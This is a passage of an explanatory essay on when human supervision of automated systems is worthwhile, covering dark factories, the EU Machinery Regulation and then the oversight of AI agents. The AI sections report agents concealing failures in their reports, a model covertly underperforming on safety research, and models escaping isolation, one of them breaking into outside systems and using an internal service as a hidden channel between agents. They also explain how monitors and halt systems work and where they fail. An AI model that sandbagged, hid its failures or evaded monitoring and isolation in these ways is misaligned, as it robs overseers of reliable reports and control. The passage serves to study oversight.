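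Even when the possible accident is terrible, a watcher is justified only if someone could notice the failure in time to prevent it. Defenders of the strong claim are right to insist on this, because companies sometimes assign a person to a dangerous system mainly so they can say someone is there. The watcher must also not rely on the automatic system's sensors.

The failure rate is the least certain part of the calculation. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of operation without one, perhaps added up across many identical plants. If the true rate is once in 200 years, the expected loss after the automatic check is $1 million a year, and a watcher who prevents half of it is again worth paying. Many systems that people call very reliable haven't run long enough to prove it, and this uncertainty is a better reason for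 a human check than the severity of the accident alone.

Removing the human supervisor to see what happens is also a poor test, because many other things will have changed by the time any effect shows in the accident figures. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate that in a system with one fatal accident per ten million operations, a safety change can take up to six years to show in those figures.

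### Factories that run in the dark

The strong claim would be more than a goal if factories already ran without people. The usual example is Fanuc, a Japanese company whose robots build other robots. *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from the American trade association AMT, reports that Fanuc has run a "lights-out" factory since 2001, making about 50 robots every 24 hours and running unsupervised for up to 30 days. Machine Design's *Barely There* attributes the same figures to "one estimate" and traces the work behind the factory to the 1980s. The figures are therefore old, and their origin is uncertain.

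"Up to 30 days" is also weak evidence of how long a typical run lasts. If stops come at random, a factory must average about 285 days between stops to have a 90% chance of running for 30 days without one. But if a factory stops every ten days on average, about one in 20 of its runs will still last at least 30 days, or roughly 36 runs in 20 years. Both factories could truthfully advertise runs of "up to 30 days". People still do the preventive maintenance, programming and general supervision at Fanuc, according to the trade website Industrial Automation India.

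In *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?*, Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a newer example, a Chang'An car factory in Chongqing, China, that opened in 2024. It has more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles and assembles a car every 60 seconds. They call it a "dark factory" because it could "theoretically" operate without human labour, so the term doesn't mean that the factory has no workers.

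A factory with 2,000 machines is unlikely to run for long without help. If each machine ran for a year between stops, the factory would have a stop about every four and a half hours. If each ran for 1,000 hours, the factory would have two stops an hour. Spare machines and stocks of parts could keep some of these stops from halting production, but somebody would still have to clear them.

The phone maker Xiaomi has a factory in Beijing with 11 production lines. According to VnExpress' *No lights, no workers*, its founder, Lei Jun, said that "100% of the key processes are automated". People may still do the other processes. The same article reports that Xiaomi's car plant has more than 700 robots and few workers in sight. Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'* adds that the company began retraining assembly workers as robotics technicians in 2024, so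 at least some of the labour has moved from making products to looking after machines.

The phone factory can make ten million phones a year. If its lines share the work equally and run around the clock, an undetected fault on one line would affect about 100 phones an hour. A factory with nobody inside therefore needs better automatic inspection than one with people on the floor. The trade-show organiser IMTS warns that unattended factories risk costly failures if nobody catches problems quickly, and says they work best for making large numbers of similar products. Its list of requirements for them includes remote monitoring, tool maintenance and skilled staff.

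Smaller firms often run unattended only at night. Plastics Machinery & Manufacturing's *Can you operate your plant lights-out?* describes plants that alert staff to problems by telephone. An equipment representative told the magazine that more customers want to run overnight and "just roll over and look at their phone" to check that the parts are still good. Someone who answers a call from the machine is tending it, but someone who has to wake up every night to check the parts is monitoring it and still has a supervision job.

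Engineers at these factories have removed people from production for hours or days at a time, but they haven't shown that a factory can run without anyone to maintain it, restart it or respond to its alerts. A visitor judging a claim that a factory runs without people should check how often it stops, how many hours technicians spend inside, and which faults only customers found.

### Watching a new system

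A new or heavily modified system needs watching because its engineers don't yet know how it fails. The people who watch it collect information that the engineers will later use to make repairs and add automatic stops. Watching at this stage is compatible with even the strong claim, since the system is not finished yet.

The danger is that the watching outlasts its purpose, as Waymo's early confirmation checks for dark traffic signals did. A company can avoid this by deciding before it starts what will end the watching. Reasonable criteria are:

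1. Engineers have traced every fault seen so far, and have removed it or added a check that catches it.
2. The system has run with every product, shift and changeover, and in any weather that affects it.
3. The automatic checks have caught deliberately inserted faults.
4. No new kind of silent failure has appeared for a period that the company set in advance.
5. Someone can answer a call within the time that the system can safely wait.

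The length of the period in the fourth criterion depends on how many failures the company can tolerate and how many its watchers notice. To be 95% confident that new kinds of silent failure occur less than once every 1,000 hours, the company must go about 3,000 hours without seeing one. If its watchers notice only 75% of silent failures, that rises to 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months of continuous running. Inspecting the product as well would catch more of the failures and shorten the period.

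The people watching the machine can also leave in stages, first for one cycle, then for an hour and then for a shift. During this period, the factory should hold back what the machine makes while they are away until someone has inspected it, so that a failure leads only to an inspection and some scrap. After a new product, a major repair or a software update, the factory should watch again, but only for faults that the change could have caused.

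### A law that requires a remote supervisor

Some companies will not be allowed to remove the supervisor. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless warehouse trucks. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old rules before then. The regulation largely leaves road vehicles to other laws, so it doesn't govern robotaxis.

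Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a "supervisory function". The regulation defines this as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders. The supervisor may only order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. These orders must work only when the machine's protective devices are operating and the supervisor can see its movement and working area, either directly or through a device such as a camera. The machine must not be able to run when the supervisory function is inactive.

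The regulation requires the machine's own control system to perform the safety functions, even while following a supervisor's order, so preventing collisions does not depend on the supervisor. The machine must also work inside a protected enclosure, detect nearby people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. A separate ergonomics rule requires manufacturers to take into account the principle of avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".

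This is close to jidoka, with an added legal duty to respond to the andon signal. The law conflicts with the strong claim because it would require even a perfectly reliable machine to have an active link to a supervisor. But like Toyota's approach, it is meant to avoid continuous monitoring.

The machine has to alert the supervisor to unforeseen situations as well as dangerous ones. This requirement will be hard to meet in full, because engineers can't write a specific alarm for something they haven't foreseen. They can set alarms for general signs of trouble, such as a truck making no progress for a minute or using more power than usual, but a truck that drives smoothly to the wrong place would trigger neither. The rules on the supervisory function also set no maximum response time and no limit on the number of machines per supervisor, so a company still has to work out its own staffing.

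In July 2026, the European Union amended the regulation so that the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. These requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe, explains that the change is meant to spare manufacturers a second assessment under the EU AI Act. The amendment leaves the January 2027 date unchanged.

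### Deciding whether someone should stay

Each kind of failure should get its own decision, because a single machine can jam loudly every few minutes and also have a dangerous silent failure. In the table, "frequent" means too often for the person to do other useful work between calls. A failure is "severe" if it could injure someone or cost far more than a year of watching. Detection is "good" if the watcher catches enough inserted faults before the deadline to justify the cost of watching, after allowing for harm from false alarms.

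| Interventions | Does the system report the failure? | Severity | Time available to act | Measured detection | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Yes | Low | Any | Not needed | Keep someone to tend the system while engineers trace the causes |
| Rare | Yes | Any | Long enough to call someone | Not needed | Remove the watcher and put someone on call |
| Any | Yes | High | Too short to call someone | Test the response instead | Build an automatic move to a safe state, and keep trained staff close by until it works |
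| Any | No | Low | Any | Any | Inspect samples of the output, add a check if it is cheap, and stop watching |
| Any | No | High | Long enough for a watcher to act | Good | Keep the watcher, add an independent automatic check, then review whether both are worth the cost |
| Any | No | High | Long enough for a watcher to act | Poor | Improve the job or the display and add a check, but keep the watcher until something else does better |
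| Any | No | High | Too short for any person | Irrelevant | Build automatic protection, and restrict or stop the system until it exists |
| Not yet known | Not yet known | Any | Any | Test early | Watch until the system meets the criteria for ending commissioning |

The carton-packing machine's jams are frequent, harmless and obvious, so someone has to tend the machine while engineers look for the cause. A label that drifts off centre can go unnoticed but does little harm, and a camera or regular sampling can catch it. A wrong label also does little harm if the cartons hold screws. But if they hold food and the correct label warns of nuts, the same fault could kill a customer, so the factory should keep someone watching at least until a barcode reader has passed the same tests.

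## Supervising AI agents and AI decision systems

A barcode reader can take over the search for wrong labels because an engineer can specify the right one. AI systems increasingly do work that nobody can specify this way, such as summarising a contract or deciding whom to interview for a job. Some of these systems only recommend or decide. Others are agents, which plan a step towards a goal, carry it out with software tools, observe the result and repeat. People tend an agent when they restart it after it gets stuck, monitor it when they look for errors it hasn't reported, and approve its work when it needs permission to delete a file.

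Much of the method for machines also applies to AI agents. A company can log every intervention, calculate the mean time between assists and use the interference formula to estimate how many agents one person can assist. The method works less well where it relies on a defined normal state.

### No design condition to restore

Someone tracing repeated jams starts by cleaning the machine and returning it to its design condition. A language model doesn't get dirty or wear out, and reloading it produces the same model with the same weaknesses. But the software around it can deteriorate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the harness, which turns its output into actions, and the scaffold, which gives it tools and memory. A password may have expired, or someone may have changed the agent's instructions. Restoring the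 last version that worked is the nearest equivalent of wiping the belt in the yoghurt plant.

If the errors continue, the fault is probably in the model or in the choice of task. A company that rents its model from a developer can't repair the model, so the company has to add a check, switch models or stop using AI for that task.

A model can also get worse at its task without changing. Gaube and colleagues list model drift, in which performance degrades over time, among the risks of AI systems. For example, a fraud detector trained on last year's frauds may miss new kinds of fraud this year.

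### Errors that look like finished work

A broken warp thread is easy to see, but a summary that omits the most important clause of a contract can read as well as a correct one. Reid and colleagues describe software as something of an exception, because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the work. A long-term plan has no correct answer to compare it with, and early errors compound. If each of 20 steps has a 99% chance of being right, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong, and the error may not be visible in the finished plan.

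An agent's own account of its work is not an independent check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' written reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, or their reports concealed failures. A reviewer who reads only the report is in much the same position as the operators at Milford Haven, whose screens showed a closed valve as open. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed the problem.

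### What 36 programmers missed

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch silent errors in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people each used the agent for six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a defect that made an automatic check fail, and one with a silent defect that passed the check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

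Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. So a manager will learn very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

Few of the participants had simply accepted the program. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The program had a silent defect | 71 |
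| The participant did some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| The participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check of this kind.)

The largest drop-off was between reviewers who did some check and those who did a relevant one. In one task, a program that was supposed to total a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Reviewers seem to need a list of what could go wrong with the particular job more than encouragement to check harder.

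Skill in the programming language also helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking for the defect.

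The study also examined whether a visible failure makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a correct program came in between. This resembles the complacency found in the flight-simulator experiments, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Over the whole study, participants did about as well before seeing a visible failure as after it.

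Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After the first round, participants saw how their programs had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. This somewhat supports telling reviewers promptly about the inserted faults they miss. But practice could explain part of the rise, and one participant said that seeing the results made them suspect the questions might contain a trap.

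The 39% could be higher or lower than the rate in a real workplace. A third of the programs contained a silent defect, and people usually detect a larger share of faults when faults are common. But one participant admitted making less effort because the tasks seemed unimportant. The rate also ranged from 8% for one defect to 75% for another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

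### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using AI agents erodes the abilities that people need to oversee them. They present a position, with no experiment of their own, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than its user can read them.
2. The user, who also wants to finish the job, receives repeated requests for approval and stops paying close attention. This is "approval fatigue".
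3. Shortcuts replace checking. In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.
4. The user does less of the work by hand and gradually loses the skill to judge it, as Bainbridge warned of plant operators.
5. Developers train models partly on human feedback, so poor oversight may shape the next model too.

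*Looks Fine to Me* supports the third step, since many participants relied on generic checks. The evidence for the fourth is weaker, and some of it comes from studies of quite different activities, such as one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. In the programming study, people who often used agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than people who seldom did. This is evidence against a large, rapid loss of skill, but a comparison of 36 people who differ in many other ways can't rule out a slow one. A company could test for a slow loss by inserting defects into the same people's work every few months.

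Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add friction that slows users down before important decisions. The friction has to be rare, or it will become another prompt that people dismiss. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that employers should rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them ways to keep up their skills.

### How often users approve and interrupt an agent

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. This may reflect approval fatigue, but the figure alone can't establish that. If 99 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them and someone who never reads them will approve 100%. An employer could tell these reviewers apart by inserting harmful requests, with the actions disabled.

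In an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

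Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving every step to monitoring and stepping in. That may be sensible, since they are more likely to know which steps matter. But people who use a tool 750 times are not a random sample of those who try it, and may have worked differently from the start. The interruption rate also leaves out errors that nobody noticed. Both sets of figures predate the models in use at the end of 2026, which can do longer tasks between messages.

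### Sending reviewers only the suspicious requests

If people can't review everything well, a company can use a filter to choose what they see. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are harmful.

| What reviewers see | Harmful requests they see | Share of those they catch | Harmful requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests | 5 | 40% | 3 |
| 50 requests from a good filter | 4 | 90% | 1.4 |
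| 50 requests from a poor filter | 2 | 90% | 3.2 |

With the good filter, one harmful request never reaches the reviewers, and they miss an average of 0.4 of the other four. With the poor filter, three never reach the reviewers, and they miss an average of 0.2 of the other two. The reviewers catch 90% of the harmful requests they see in both cases, but the poor filter leaves the company slightly worse off than if they read everything.

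The improvement from 40% to 90% is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect some improvement. Reading 1,000 requests at 30 seconds each takes over eight hours. In the same time, reviewers could spend ten minutes on each of 50 requests. Harmful requests would also be more common, making up 8% of what reviewers see from the good filter, compared with 0.5% of the full list.

Filtering is better than reviewing everything if

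share of harmful requests the filter sends on × share of those that reviewers catch > share that reviewers would catch in the full list.

Here the filter must send the reviewers at least 0.4/0.9, or 44%, of the harmful requests. If the reviewers improved only to 60%, the filter would have to send them at least 67%.

The company can't tell from what the reviewers catch whether its filter meets this standard, because the reviewers never see the requests the filter doesn't send on. Checking a random sample of those requests helps only a little. If three of the 950 are harmful, a sample of 100 has about a 28% chance of containing even one. Testing the filter with requests known to be harmful is more efficient. The good filter should send on about 16 of 20 such requests and the poor one about eight, if the test requests are as hard to recognise as real ones.

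日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent, Codex, to turn on a similar filter called Auto-Review. It picks out operations that could be dangerous and refers them back to the user.

### A gate or a switch

The Claude Code users who stopped approving each action took on a different kind of role. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles that a person can have in a decision process. In a constitutive role, the process can't produce an output without the person's contribution. In a corrective role, the process produces its output by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it.

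Suppose an AI system rejects job applicants. If it sends a rejection only after a manager clicks "approve", the manager's role is constitutive. If it sends all rejections at five o'clock unless the manager objects, the role is corrective. The difference matters most when the manager is away. Applicants then wait if approval is required, as some driverless taxis did at dark traffic lights, but if the manager can only object, the system sends the rejections without anyone having read them.

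A gate offers little protection if the person approves everything without thinking. Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared, and is in a position, to monitor a process and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. They see oversight as corrective and argue that a well-prepared person at a switch may protect people better than an inattentive one at a gate.

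People can intervene before an output takes effect, or review a week's outputs and change how the system handles later cases. They can also set limits in advance. A driver can't correct an automatic emergency brake in the moment, but someone can adjust the distance at which it triggers. Such limits may be the most practical way to control an agent that acts faster than anyone can read. They also let engineers define some abnormalities, as they could with the loom. For example, engineers can treat spending more than $100 as abnormal even when nobody can define a good purchase.

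The same person often has both roles, as when a programmer directs an agent and looks for its mistakes. Baum and Laux warn that this person may lack the critical distance needed for oversight. Long use of a system can reduce that distance further. After years of working with software that warns of dangerous changes in patients, a doctor may come to assess danger the way the software does, and then be less likely to notice what it misses. A company can add an independent overseer at another level, or show users where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

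### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that a law requiring human oversight could do harm, since the oversight itself may do little good. Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, yet the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable because a person appears to make the final decision. Agencies can then adopt tools that they should have rejected, and both agencies and vendors can avoid responsibility for the harm.

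An agency can meet a requirement for human review and still make worse decisions than its staff made alone. Suppose the staff get 10% of decisions wrong. The agency buys an algorithm that gets 20% wrong, and the staff correct 40% of those errors. Even if they never overturn a correct decision, 12% of decisions are now wrong.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process. This is close to the weak form of the Toyota view, since under both, someone checks whether the system is fit for the job before assigning a person to watch it.

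Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that if people give up control entirely, responsibility becomes too unclear to hold anyone accountable. They would give people more authority over riskier work. AI could handle data entry alone and moderate content under supervision, but a person would make the final decision in high-risk work such as robotic surgery.

This reply explains why people may want a human decision-maker, but it doesn't show that the person will catch the errors. Green's objection applies most strongly to high-risk cases, where misplaced trust in the reviewer does the most harm. Gaube and colleagues support human oversight, but they also warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

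A better reply is that the law can require effective oversight. Baum and Laux cite experiments, by Green and a colleague, in which algorithmic risk scores changed people's decisions and sometimes made them worse or less fair. They conclude that a person's presence isn't enough and that overseers need preparation and a real ability to intervene. They acknowledge that it is hard to specify how effective oversight must be.

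Green could accept much of this, since an agency with good evidence that its oversight works would pass the proposed test. The remaining dispute is whether the agency must produce that evidence before it uses the algorithm, as Green proposes. Under a general duty of effective oversight, failures may emerge only after the algorithm is in use. Requiring evidence first seems better for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as refusing someone bail. But it would be too strict if officials rejected every imperfect reviewer, because an imperfect reviewer can still prevent a lot of harm. The fairest comparison is between the errors that the algorithm and its reviewer make together and the errors of the agency's previous process.

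### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes the approach of demanding effective oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, they must enable the people in charge to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
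- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Organisations that use these systems also have duties. Another article requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An employer who gives reviewers no power to reject an AI's recommendation has designed the job badly and would also have a legal problem under this article.

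Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. In general, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act therefore uses human approval before action as well as the ability to stop a system. The approval role is constitutive, so it fits awkwardly with Baum and Laux's view that oversight is corrective by nature.

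The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws cover. An ordinary coding agent is usually not a high-risk system, so much of the work that programmers now supervise falls outside the article.

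The article sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum time for stopping the system. A provider could build a stop button that works perfectly but give the overseer no way to tell when to press it. The law's ban on ineffective oversight will have little effect in such cases unless regulators ask for test results.

### Stopping an AI system by order or by detection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company controls its most advanced models from training to release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the models, partly because training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody looks at individually. One mathematics project used 10,000 agents, and one person would need about 28 hours to check each of them for ten seconds.

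The company's central halt system is the subject of a separate article, OpenAI's *Control Room*. It tracks the jobs that run models across the company's research computers, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. Control Room receives the identity of the job to stop.
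2. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If the job no longer has permission, the software refuses the request.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. The stop works even if researchers haven't built one into their own programs. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses requests until Control Room is working again. A packing machine that runs only while it receives a signal from its camera works the same way.

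When people order a stop, the 35 seconds begin only after someone has noticed a problem and decided what to do. OpenAI's monitoring can also stop jobs automatically. 日本時事新聞 reports that if the monitoring finds that a model in research has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job. For other problems, according to 凤凰网, the monitors either raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk.

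On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a way round its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later. The job still ran for two and a half hours, as Stan (2026) also reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, so at least 132 of those 150 minutes passed after the person had started looking. An automatic stop within 35 seconds of detection would have ended the job in under 16 minutes. A faster way to carry out a person's stop order would have helped much less if most of the delay came from deciding whether to give it.

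OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers. An earlier incident, in July, had taken longer to discover. A model under test got past its isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It had used an internal service for software packages to reach the internet, and also as a message board between agents that were supposed to be separate. That service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

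An automatic stop suits a case like the September one because engineers can define the abnormality. They can specify that a job should not contact the internet, even if they can't specify a good answer to a research question. A needless stop also does little harm if the job can resume later. If it wastes $1,000 of computing and a real escape would do $1 million of harm, the threshold formula favors stopping whenever the chance of an escape is above about 0.1%. Signs that are harder to define, such as reasoning that looks deceptive, will produce more false alarms. A person should probably judge those cases, with the job pausing automatically if they haven't decided by a deadline.

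Stopping a model from producing more output doesn't undo what it has already done. If an agent could be stopped halfway through a bank transfer, its engineers have to decide beforehand whether to complete or reverse the transfer, and assign that task to software that keeps running after the model stops.
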